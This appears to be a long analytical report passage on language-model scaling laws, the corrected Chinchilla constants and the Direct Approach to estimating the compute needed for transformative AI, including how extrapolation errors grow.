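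Hoffmann's team tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. That budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks.

### Correcting the constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the formula's constants. They didn't have the data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a graph in the original paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They left out five runs with unusually high losses and fitted the formula to the other 240.

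| Constant | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 | Standard error of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The published constants fitted the data badly for two reasons. The paper rounded *b* to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. The fitting program also averaged the errors instead of adding them up, so it stopped too early. Hoffmann's team confirmed this second mistake, which also produced error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

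The correction supports the paper's main advice. The published constants implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods suggested about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla. The corrected constants also give about 20.

The correction matters a lot, however, for extending the curve. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.92 nats with the published constants and 1.97 with the corrected ones, a difference of less than 3%. But the reducible part of that loss is 0.23 nats with the published constants and 0.16 with the corrected ones. If developers split their compute optimally between model size and training data, halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times as much compute with the published constants and about 49 times as much with the corrected ones.

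### Predicting a large run in advance

A formula can fit past training runs well and still fail on the next one, so the best test is to predict a large run's result before it finishes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any results from the run. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate and shows the match on a graph, but gives no figure for the error.

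OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

Meta fitted scaling curves to training runs of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP before training its largest Llama 3 model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the best model size for that much compute was 402 billion parameters, and Meta chose 405 billion. Meta also forecast the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the forecast was slightly too low.

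Delphi, a set of open models built to study scaling, is a stricter test because its developers registered their forecast beforehand. They used runs about 300 times smaller to predict the final loss of a 10^23 FLOP run to within 0.2%, according to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a scaling law for models of particle-physics data that predicted five larger runs to within 0.7%.

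| Run | Compute, relative to the largest run behind the forecast | What developers forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | At least 10,000 times | Loss on OpenAI's code | Close match |
| GPT-4 | At least 1,000 times | Success on HumanEval | Mostly accurate, too high for the easiest problems |
| Llama 3 405B | 3,800 times | Score on ARC Challenge | Slightly too low |
| Largest Delphi model | About 300 times | Loss | Within 0.2% |
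| Particle-physics models | Up to 113 times | Loss | Within 0.7% |

These results are good evidence that loss follows a regular curve when developers keep to one training recipe. But stating the errors as percentages of total loss makes them look smaller than they are, because most of the loss is irreducible. With the corrected constants, only about 8% of Chinchilla's loss is reducible. An error of 1% in the total would therefore be about 13% of the reducible part, which corresponds to roughly a twofold error in compute. An error of 0.2% would correspond to an error of about 15% in compute.

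The published record may also make forecasts look more accurate than they are, because a company has little reason to publish one that failed. A forecast's accuracy depends on how researchers fit the curve. *Meta Models* (2026) describes fitting the standard Chinchilla formula to 81 of the smaller Delphi runs. The fitted formula missed the seven larger runs by 0.149 nats on average, compared with 0.018 for the Delphi team's own forecast.

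### How well the data determine the curve

Studies often mistakenly leave out the irreducible loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published results and finds that nearly all studies that leave it out report a compute exponent of about 0.05, as Kaplan's team did. The original Chinchilla constants imply an exponent of about 0.15 for the reducible loss alone. The two exponents are consistent because total loss includes a part that can't fall, so it falls more slowly than the reducible loss.

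Leaving out the irreducible term makes little difference within the range of the data but can matter a great deal beyond it. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests the formula with and without the term on Pythia, a family of open language models. Without the term, the formula predicted a loss 0.5 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding it cut the error on one text-prediction test from 22% to 6%.

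Even with the right terms, several very different curves can fit the same runs. Over the measured range, a curve that drops steeply towards a high irreducible loss can look almost the same as one that drops gently towards a low irreducible loss. The published and corrected Chinchilla constants differ in roughly this way.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested how much predictions can differ between scaling curves that fit the same data. They used four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla and Llama 3 data. For each set, they fitted the standard formula in close to the usual way, then searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well. They compared the most extreme curves at 300 times the largest measured compute. The curves' predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

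Part of this range comes from the usual fitting program, which doesn't always find the best constants. But better fitting may not remove the problem. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75 in compute.

This is compatible with the successful forecasts in the table, which all predicted the loss from a given amount of compute. Estimating a compute requirement means predicting the compute needed for a given loss, which is much harder because the curve is so flat that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

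The formula itself may also be wrong. It adds the effects of having too few parameters and too little data, treating them as independent. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the two interact. On one large collection of runs, both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation in loss, but the standard one had about three times the error of the new one when predicting the loss of models larger than those used in the fit.

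Extrapolating from very small experiments is especially risky. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tests a formula that also covers repeated use of the same text. It fits the formula to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters and predicts the loss of models with up to 600 million. The paper describes the result as a clean transfer, but the typical error was about 8% of the loss, far more than in the Delphi forecast.

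### From loss to performance on tasks

The link between loss and useful abilities is less regular than the scaling of loss itself. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

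The text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. When Lourie's team measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on one collection of web text improved faster on CoQA, a question-answering test, than models trained on another. When the team measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. Details of the test also matter. One study found that performance on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell, while another, which used a different number of answer choices, found a clean trend.

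This doesn't mean that most tasks are unpredictable for every model. The 46 tasks came from a study whose largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, so some of the models may have been too small to do more than guess. Models trained in similar ways also tend to perform similarly once they reach the same loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* finds this even when some models are trained repeatedly on the same text and others on paraphrases of it.

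More flexible methods can also reduce prediction errors. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how accuracy would change on 66 tasks. Its average error was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a standard S-shaped curve.

Meta and the Delphi team forecast test scores in two steps. They first predicted a continuous measure, such as the probability a model would give to the correct answer, and then used a second curve to convert it into a score. This helps because a model can improve steadily before its score changes. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 20% but a wrong answer still has a higher probability, the score stays the same. The Delphi models' scores stayed near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, even when these probabilities were improving smoothly.

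Fitting the second curve requires models that already do well on the task. Meta used its older Llama 2 models, and the Delphi team used models from other developers. A forecaster of transformative AI can't do the same, because no transformative models exist to supply the top end of the curve. The two-step method is therefore better evidence about how the next model will do on a familiar test than about how much compute an entirely new ability would need.

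### Why loss might follow a power law

Researchers could extend the curve more safely if they knew why loss follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in resources removes the same fraction of the reducible loss. Several explanations exist, and all may be partly right.

One explanation for the power law in the loss concerns the geometry of the data. Data varies in many directions, but a few account for most of the variation, and the importance of the rest can decline as a power law. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, larger models trained on more data capture more of these directions, and the remaining error comes from the ones they haven't captured. The loss therefore follows the pattern in the data, and if that pattern ended, the power law in the loss would end too.

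A second explanation divides what a model learns into discrete skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. If the second most common skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on, then the skills a model still lacks after learning the first *n* contribute a loss roughly proportional to 1/*n*. The overall loss curve is smooth even though each skill may appear suddenly, which fits the jumps Lourie's team found on some tasks. But forecasters can't tell from the theory where the skills needed for original scientific research come in the order.

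Other researchers derive scaling laws from the statistics of language. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, by which the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. With further assumptions, this implies that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length, then that the amount of information does too, and finally that loss follows a scaling law. Why information in language grows this way is still an open question.

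In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponent for training data without fitting it to any training runs. They based the prediction on measurements of how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. Their predictions closely matched experiments with small models on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. This is the most convincing of the explanations because the experiments could have proved it wrong, but it covers only cases where the amount of training data limits performance.

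But the statistics of language can't fully explain these power laws. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes models trained to predict sequences made by moving at random between connected points. Their losses followed power laws about as closely as language models' losses do, and sometimes more closely.

None of these theories justifies extending a curve many orders of magnitude beyond the measurements. Each explains the power law in the loss by assuming some regularity in the training data or in the skills a model must learn, and researchers have checked those regularities only over a limited range.

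## From a loss curve to a compute requirement

To get a compute requirement from a scaling law, forecasters need to know how low the loss has to be before a model is transformative. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, answer this with the Direct Approach, in which they ask how much of a model's writing an expert would have to read to tell it from a human's. They argue that if the expert could read a whole scientific paper and still not be sure whether a human wrote it, the model could do the work of writing one.

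### Loss as evidence

Suppose people continue "She opened the front door with her" with "key" 80% of the time, but a model does so only 40% of the time. A judge who starts with even odds and sees "key" should then favour the human by 2 to 1, because a human is twice as likely to write it. The evidence from this word is the logarithm of that ratio, ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Other words will favour the model, but over a long human text the evidence adds up in favour of the human. The average evidence per token, for a perfect judge who knows exactly how likely each word is from either writer, is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It equals the model's loss minus the entropy of human text. Barnett and Besiroglu take that entropy to be the irreducible loss E in the Chinchilla formula, so the divergence equals the reducible loss.

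The judge reads until the evidence reaches some chosen level of confidence. On average this takes about

tokens needed = ln(odds required) / reducible loss per token

For odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of evidence. The full derivation, which builds on the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, also accounts for judges who stop at the wrong answer. Including them reduces the average amount of text read by about 2% at odds of 100 to 1, and by a fifth at 90% confidence.

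### Working through the numbers

With the published Chinchilla constants, rounded as most people quote them, the formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

A developer with 10^24 FLOP gets the lowest loss by training a model with about 41 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens. The second term is then 0.10 and the third is 0.12, so the reducible loss is 0.22 nats per token. At that loss, a perfect judge needs about 21 tokens, or roughly one sentence, to reach odds of 100 to 1. At 10^35 FLOP, the reducible loss is 0.0045 nats per token and the judge needs about 1,000 tokens.

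| Training FLOP | Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss | Tokens for a perfect judge | Tokens for a judge 53 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^10 | 4.0 × 10^12 | 0.22 | 21 | 1,100 |
| 10^30 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 7.9 × 10^15 | 0.027 | 174 | 9,200 |
| 10^35 | 3.8 × 10^15 | 4.4 × 10^18 | 0.0045 | 1,020 | 54,000 |
| 10^40 | 6.9 × 10^17 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.00077 | 6,000 | 320,000 |

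The relationship between compute and reading length, which Barnett and Besiroglu describe as linear, is a straight line only on logarithmic axes. Ten times as much compute makes the judge read only 1.4 times as far, and making it read ten times as far takes about three million times as much compute. Small disagreements about the required length therefore become large disagreements about the required FLOP. When the research group Convergence Analysis raised the required length tenfold in a later version of the model, the median arrival date moved from 2033 to 2057.

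### Allowing for human judges

The last column of the table accounts for people being much worse at this than a perfect judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a trained human needs more text than a perfect judge by a constant factor, which they call the slowdown. A slowdown of 53 means that the person either gives each piece of evidence 1/53 of its proper weight or notices only one piece in 53, and both give the same answer on average.

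Nobody had measured the slowdown, so the authors asked their colleagues at Epoch AI for guesses. The combined guess had a 15th percentile of 9.85 and an 85th percentile of 289, which puts the median at about 53. They chose the required length the same way, with 15th and 85th percentiles of 3,129 and 141,714 tokens. For comparison, Epoch calculates that the average scientific paper is 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens.

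At 90% confidence, the level the authors use in their graph of the results, the middle of both guesses gives about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. This is also Cotra's median for the medium horizon, but the match means little because the range is so wide. If the two guesses are independent, the middle 80% of the distribution covers about 18 orders of magnitude, even if the scaling law is exactly right. When Convergence Analysis ran the authors' code, which also allows for uncertainty in the scaling law, the median was 10^36 FLOP with the published constants and 10^34 with the corrected ones.

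The authors' distribution also gave some probability to requirements below 10^25 FLOP, which developers had already reached without producing transformative AI. They assumed that the chance of success rises smoothly with compute, and used these failures to lower the probability of requirements somewhat above 10^25 FLOP as well as those below it. Cutting the distribution off at 10^25 FLOP would have implied that this amount was certainly too little and slightly more was quite likely to be enough.

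Barnett's own central estimate was narrower, at 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He suggested judging the slowdown from how long Chinchilla's writing stays coherent. Someone who thinks Chinchilla can write a coherent tweet but not a coherent short blog post should choose a slowdown between 10 and 50, which gives about 10^31 to 10^35 FLOP for a paper of 5,600 tokens at 90% confidence. Barnett considered 10^40 FLOP a reasonable hard ceiling. The requirement would also be about 10^40 if a perfect judge needed a whole paper to reach 100 to 1.

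The compute estimate also depends on how confident the judge must be. Requiring odds of 100 to 1 instead of 90% confidence lowers the estimate about 120-fold, because the judge needs to read more text to be more certain, so a worse model can go undetected for the length of a paper.

### Whether indistinguishable writing is competent

The argument for the central premise is that any defect in a model's work would help a judge identify the model. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster can identify only after 250 moves, on average. Hardly any games last that long, so the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. Training also pushes a model towards passing this kind of test. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that predicting the next token amounts to matching the distribution of the training text.

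This argument is convincing for a perfect judge but much less so for a human one. At 10^35 FLOP, the model's reducible loss adds up to about 25 nats over a 5,600-token paper. A perfect judge would be sure whether the model or a human wrote the paper within the first fifth of it. A human judge, if 53 times slower, would finish the paper with less than half a nat of evidence, or odds of about 1.6 to 1.

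But 25 nats is enough to hide a serious failure. A model could match scientists on every token except the one that carries the decisive idea, give that idea about a hundred-billionth of the probability a scientist would, and still have a loss this low. Its papers would read like real ones but almost never contain the idea. The remaining loss is more likely to be spread over many small differences, such as a preference for one synonym over another, in which case the model might be competent with far less compute. We can't tell from the loss which is true. Assuming a worse judge lowers the compute requirement without improving the science.

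Sempere's *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) also doubts that the slowdown is constant. Judges who knew they were too cautious could correct for it, and real judges probably sometimes mistake evidence for one side as evidence for the other. A model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make an error that reveals it is a machine, as image generators did when they drew malformed hands. Sempere still considers the approximations reasonable and likes the approach.

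The results of experiments with human judges depend heavily on time and practice. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a model at once. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to expose the model. The judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three when they gave their final answers.

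Judges did far better when they had more time or more experience. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) asked people who often wrote with language models to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a person or an AI. The majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one article.

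These results support the idea that a model's success depends on the judge and the length of the test. They don't give a value for the slowdown, because that requires knowing how quickly a perfect judge would have identified the same model. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure it. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time, stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, and be rewarded for being fast and well calibrated. The researchers would then compare the number of words the volunteers read with the number a perfect judge would need, calculated from the model's loss.

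### Loss on human text and the model's own writing

Developers measure a model's loss on text that people wrote, but a judge would read text that the model wrote, where each odd choice becomes part of what the model continues from. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied this in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, using models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters to continue Wikipedia passages, stories and computer code for up to 1,024 tokens. The models became steadily less certain of the next token as they wrote, although their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over the same length.

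Larger models were barely better at this when writing prose. At the rate Cao's team considers typical, cutting the error tenfold would take 10^10 times as much data, though models improved faster on code. A reader could therefore recognize a long text as a model's work sooner than the model's loss suggests. The simple formula doesn't rule this out, since it uses the average evidence from human-written text.

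Developers can keep long outputs coherent by stopping a model from choosing very unlikely tokens or by training it further to follow instructions. Cao's team found that both methods make the model worse at predicting human text. A developer who wants good writing may therefore accept a higher loss, and a forecaster who waits for the loss to fall could miss the improvement.

Treating E as the entropy of text has another problem. Barnett and Besiroglu model language as a process whose statistics stay the same throughout a text and whose long-run averages converge, which they acknowledge is only an approximation. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four models to measure how much prediction improves as a model sees more of the preceding text. On ordinary web pages, prediction was still improving after about 10,000 characters, with no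 sign of levelling off.

A value of E fitted to models that see less context may therefore be higher than the real entropy of the text. If it were 0.01 nats per token too high, a perfect judge could reach odds of 100 to 1 within about 460 tokens, even if the model's loss had fallen to E. Designs with longer contexts might remove this limit, but they would need a new scaling law.

### Whether a paper covers the research

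The authors chose scientific papers because they expected a software system to be transformative mainly by automating science. But a paper leaves out most of the work that went into it, including the ideas that failed. Its value may also depend on facts its author had to collect. If a chemist reports that a new compound melts at 143°C, the number is useful because the chemist measured it. A model could write an equally believable temperature, and a judge without a laboratory couldn't tell it from a measured one.

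Barnett and Besiroglu allow for a judge with special tools and unlimited time, who could repeat the experiment. Such a judge would catch invented results but would also notice far more than one in 53 pieces of evidence, so the requirement would be much closer to the one for a perfect judge. It might be impossible to meet by training on text alone, because reading can't reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

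The scaling law comes from internet text, too. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) stresses that such laws depend on the data, so scientific papers may follow a different curve. Sempere wondered whether the assumptions about language hold for papers that report new discoveries. A model trained on past papers could imitate their style well and still be poor at making new discoveries.

The formula also assumes that developers won't run out of text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) reports that researchers calibrated it for training with plentiful data that the model sees only once. The 10^35 FLOP model in the table needs 4.4 × 10^18 tokens, about 15 million times as many as GPT-3. If developers can't find or generate that much useful text, they will have to repeat what they have. The formula treats repeated tokens as new, so it would then underestimate the compute requirement.

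Barnett later put less emphasis on research. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises an argument by Barnett and Ege Erdil that AI will affect the economy mostly by automating ordinary jobs. If so, a forecaster would need a threshold for those jobs rather than for research, and text describes many of them even less completely than it does science.

### Why the authors call it an upper bound

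A model doesn't have to imitate people to be as good as they are. A program can play Go extremely well with moves that no human would choose, and a model might do excellent research in a style that any expert could recognise as a machine's. Russell's team found that their expert readers relied heavily on particular words to identify AI-written articles, but those words have little to do with whether an article is any good. Training a model to use them more as people do would lower the loss without necessarily improving the article.

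Barnett and Besiroglu therefore present their result as an upper bound on the compute needed. Epoch AI calls the bound soft, but thinks it is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models of this kind remain dominant. To turn the bound into a forecast, Epoch multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between each estimate and 10^25 FLOP by five-sevenths, so an estimate of 10^35 FLOP becomes about 10^32. The choice of five-sevenths is a judgement, and nothing in the scaling law favours it over a half. Karnofsky had the same difficulty turning his biological bound into a median.

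The bound also depends on the earlier premises. If human judges overlook something essential, or if papers leave out too much of the research, a model could pass the test and still fail to transform science. The true compute requirement could then be above the supposed upper bound. Sempere more accurately describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, though the conditions are hard to meet.

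### Human performance as the finishing line

The Direct Approach still depends on people. They write the text the model has to match, they judge the result, and the length of their papers determines the length of the test.

The step from a loss curve to a compute requirement doesn't depend on how well people predict the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in random passages of web text. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player, and people who practised for about five hours did no better than the rest.

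Forecasters sometimes quoted a human perplexity of 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3, which would have put people ahead. Shlegeris's team traced that figure to a study in which people rated how human sentences seemed. The study fitted a curve to the ratings of early language models and extended it far beyond the data. If human-level prediction were enough, small models would have been transformative years ago. Matching how people write is much harder than matching how they predict, because people predicting text have to guess what the writer already knows she wants to say.

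The Direct Approach also gives a model size to compare with the one Cotra took from the brain. Under the Chinchilla formula, developers would train a model with her 3 × 10^14 parameters using about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, near the middle of Barnett's central range. This agreement only weakly supports the two estimates, because Barnett's range covers models from about 2 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^15 parameters, and the slowdown and required length behind it were guesses by people who already knew Cotra's work.

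## How errors grow when a trend is extended far beyond its data

Barnett and Besiroglu had to assume that the Chinchilla formula holds for training runs far larger than any DeepMind used to fit it. The nine compute budgets in those experiments covered 2.7 orders of magnitude. The top of Barnett's central range, 10^35 FLOP, is 13.5 orders of magnitude above the largest of those budgets, so the extrapolation spans five times as many orders of magnitude as the data.

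Extrapolations from other collections of training runs don't start much closer to the compute levels they try to predict. The compute ranges below come from Mlodozeniec and Frei. Researchers at Apple trained their models on DCLM, a collection of web text.

| Training runs | Number of runs | Compute, FLOP | Orders of magnitude measured | Orders of magnitude from there to 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
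| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 | 2.7 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Delphi | 81 | 3 × 10^18 to 4 × 10^20 | 2.0 | 14.4 |
| DCLM | 149 | 10^18 to 4 × 10^22 | 4.6 | 12.4 |

### Errors in the slope

With the published Chinchilla constants, the reducible loss is 0.22 nats at 10^24 FLOP and 0.0045 nats at 10^35, a 49-fold fall. If developers split their compute optimally, the extra compute for any such fall is

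orders of magnitude of compute = log10(factor by which the reducible loss must fall) / exponent

Dividing the base-10 logarithm of 49, which is 1.69, by the published exponent of 0.154 gives 11 orders of magnitude. An exponent of 0.134 would give 12.6, and one of 0.174 would give 9.7.

This difference hardly affects a forecast of the next model. Between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, changing the exponent by 0.02 changes the predicted loss by about 0.007 nats, or less than half a percent. Over the whole distance to the target, the same change alters the compute requirement by a factor of 20 to 40. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which uncertainty about the exponent matters more with each order of magnitude that a forecast extends beyond the measured runs.

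The corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give a steeper exponent of 0.178 and a lower reducible loss of 0.14 nats at 10^24 FLOP, so the loss can fall less from there. The last column of the table starts each curve from its own level at 10^24 FLOP.

| Constants | Exponent | Orders of magnitude for a 49-fold fall | FLOP to reach 0.0045 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, lower exponent | 0.134 | 12.6 | 4 × 10^36 |
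| Published | 0.154 | 11.0 | 10^35 |
| Published, higher exponent | 0.174 | 9.7 | 5 × 10^33 |
| Corrected, lower exponent | 0.158 | 10.7 | 3 × 10^33 |
| Corrected | 0.178 | 9.5 | 2.5 × 10^32 |
| Corrected, higher exponent | 0.198 | 8.5 | 4 × 10^31 |

The requirement therefore varies by five orders of magnitude, even though every row has the same target and the same kind of curve. The change of 0.02 is fairly large. The standard errors in the corrected fit imply an error of about 0.007 in the compute exponent if the errors in the parameter and data exponents are independent, or 0.01 if they move together. But those standard errors are valid only if the formula is right, and they apply to one set of experiments with one training recipe.

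Mistakes in fitting can be larger. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size. Halving the exponent would double the 11 orders of magnitude in the example to 22.

### Errors in the irreducible loss

The target of 0.0045 nats is tiny compared with the uncertainty in E, the irreducible loss at which the curve levels off. The published and corrected values of E differ by 0.12 nats, about 27 times the target. The standard error of the corrected value is 0.03 nats, nearly seven times the target. By contrast, at the largest of the nine Chinchilla budgets, the reducible loss is 0.40 nats under the corrected formula, so an error of 0.03 nats is only 7% of the reducible loss.

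This problem also affects the Direct Approach, even though that method is used to estimate only when the reducible loss becomes small enough and doesn't require the total. The fitted slope depends on E, because a curve that levels off at a higher loss has to fall more steeply to pass through the same measurements.

A curve that levels off at the published E can match the corrected formula's losses at both ends of the Chinchilla range. Between those ends, the two curves never differ by more than 0.02 nats, less than 1% of the loss. But the corrected formula reaches the target at 2.5 × 10^32 FLOP, while the other curve reaches it at about 1.5 × 10^35. Most of the gap between the published and corrected requirements therefore comes from the disagreement about E.

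Repeating the exercise with E moved up or down by one standard error gives curves that stay within about 0.005 nats of the corrected curve over the measured range, which is about half the uncertainty in each loss that Besiroglu's team recovered. The compute requirement still ranges from 5 × 10^31 to 10^33 FLOP.

The value of E is still uncertain, even with data from larger models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the losses of publicly released models, each given 512 bytes of context, to an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte. The best loss that any of its reference models achieved was 0.638, by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base. The achieved loss is a firm upper limit on the irreducible loss, but extrapolation is the only way to estimate how much lower the true value is. At about four bytes per token, the gap between the two figures is 0.12 nats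 per token, again about 27 times the target.

Even an accurate forecast of total loss can have a large error relative to the gap between a model and a perfect predictor. Marin Community's Delphi forecast was off by only 0.2%, but the same percentage error in a loss of 1.69 would be 0.0034 nats, three-quarters of that gap at 10^35 FLOP. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that with enough compute, the loss formula gives nearly the same result however developers divide the compute between parameters and data, and extrapolating the formula stops being informative. This is a limitation for engineers choosing a model's size, but it is more serious for the Direct Approach, whose estimate has to come from that part of the curve.

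### Bends beyond the data

So far the curve has kept a single exponent all the way. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula in which the exponent can change. With one bend, it is

y = E + k × x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g × f)

Here x is the compute, data or number of parameters, and y is the loss or error. The exponent is *c* well before the bend and *c* + *g* well after it. The bend lies at *d*, and *f* sets how gradual it is. Each additional bend adds another bracket of the same kind.

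Suppose the bend is at 10^28 FLOP, the largest measured run used 10^22, and *f* is 0.5. Then x/d is a millionth for that run, and the bracket equals 1 plus a trillionth. The measured part of the curve is almost exactly what it would be without a bend, so no one could estimate *g* or *d* from it. A more gradual bend would change the measurements more, though perhaps still too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs.

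Caballero's team trained a small network to add four-digit numbers, and its error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. Even after averaging more than a thousand runs at each dataset size, the team could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included datasets of at least 720 examples. When they simulated the curve without noise, they still needed points from datasets of at least 415 examples, so even perfect measurements from before the sharp bend would not have been enough.

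A bend in the trend could move the compute requirement a long way in either direction. In the published Chinchilla example, the requirement is 10^35 FLOP, seven orders of magnitude above 10^28. If the exponent halved at 10^28 FLOP, that gap would grow to 14 orders of magnitude and the requirement would rise to 10^42 FLOP. If the exponent doubled, the gap would shrink to 3.5 orders of magnitude and the requirement would fall to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP.

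There is good evidence that performance on tasks often bends in this way. On the benchmark that Caballero's team used, their formula with bends gave the best extrapolation on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next best formula was best on 14% and 10%. The evidence is much weaker for the loss of language models, which the Direct Approach extrapolates. On five models trained with increasing amounts of data, an ordinary power law with an irreducible term had typical errors of 0.03% to 0.17%, compared with 0.04% to 0.10% for the formula with bends. The ordinary formula did better on the smallest model.

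But small errors in the data can also hide a bend. In the artificial example where Mlodozeniec and Frei found a 75-fold disagreement about compute, the true curve bent in the middle of the measured range, where its exponent changed from 0.47 to 0.33. With ten observations and 2% noise, two curves without a bend fitted about equally well. Real losses can change course too. OpenAI's base models began to improve faster in early 2026, though a change of method could have caused that.

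### Runs that may never happen

Developers might also become unable to scale training as far as the trend projects. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030, assuming runs last two to nine months.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
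| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Present chips and networks | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, and expected power to be the first limit. Meta's largest Llama 3 model had used 16,000 chips and 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times larger would need only about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts, because chips would be more efficient, calculations would use fewer bits and the run would last longer. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^35 FLOP would need about 3 million gigawatts, roughly 6,000 times the average output of all American power stations in 2023.

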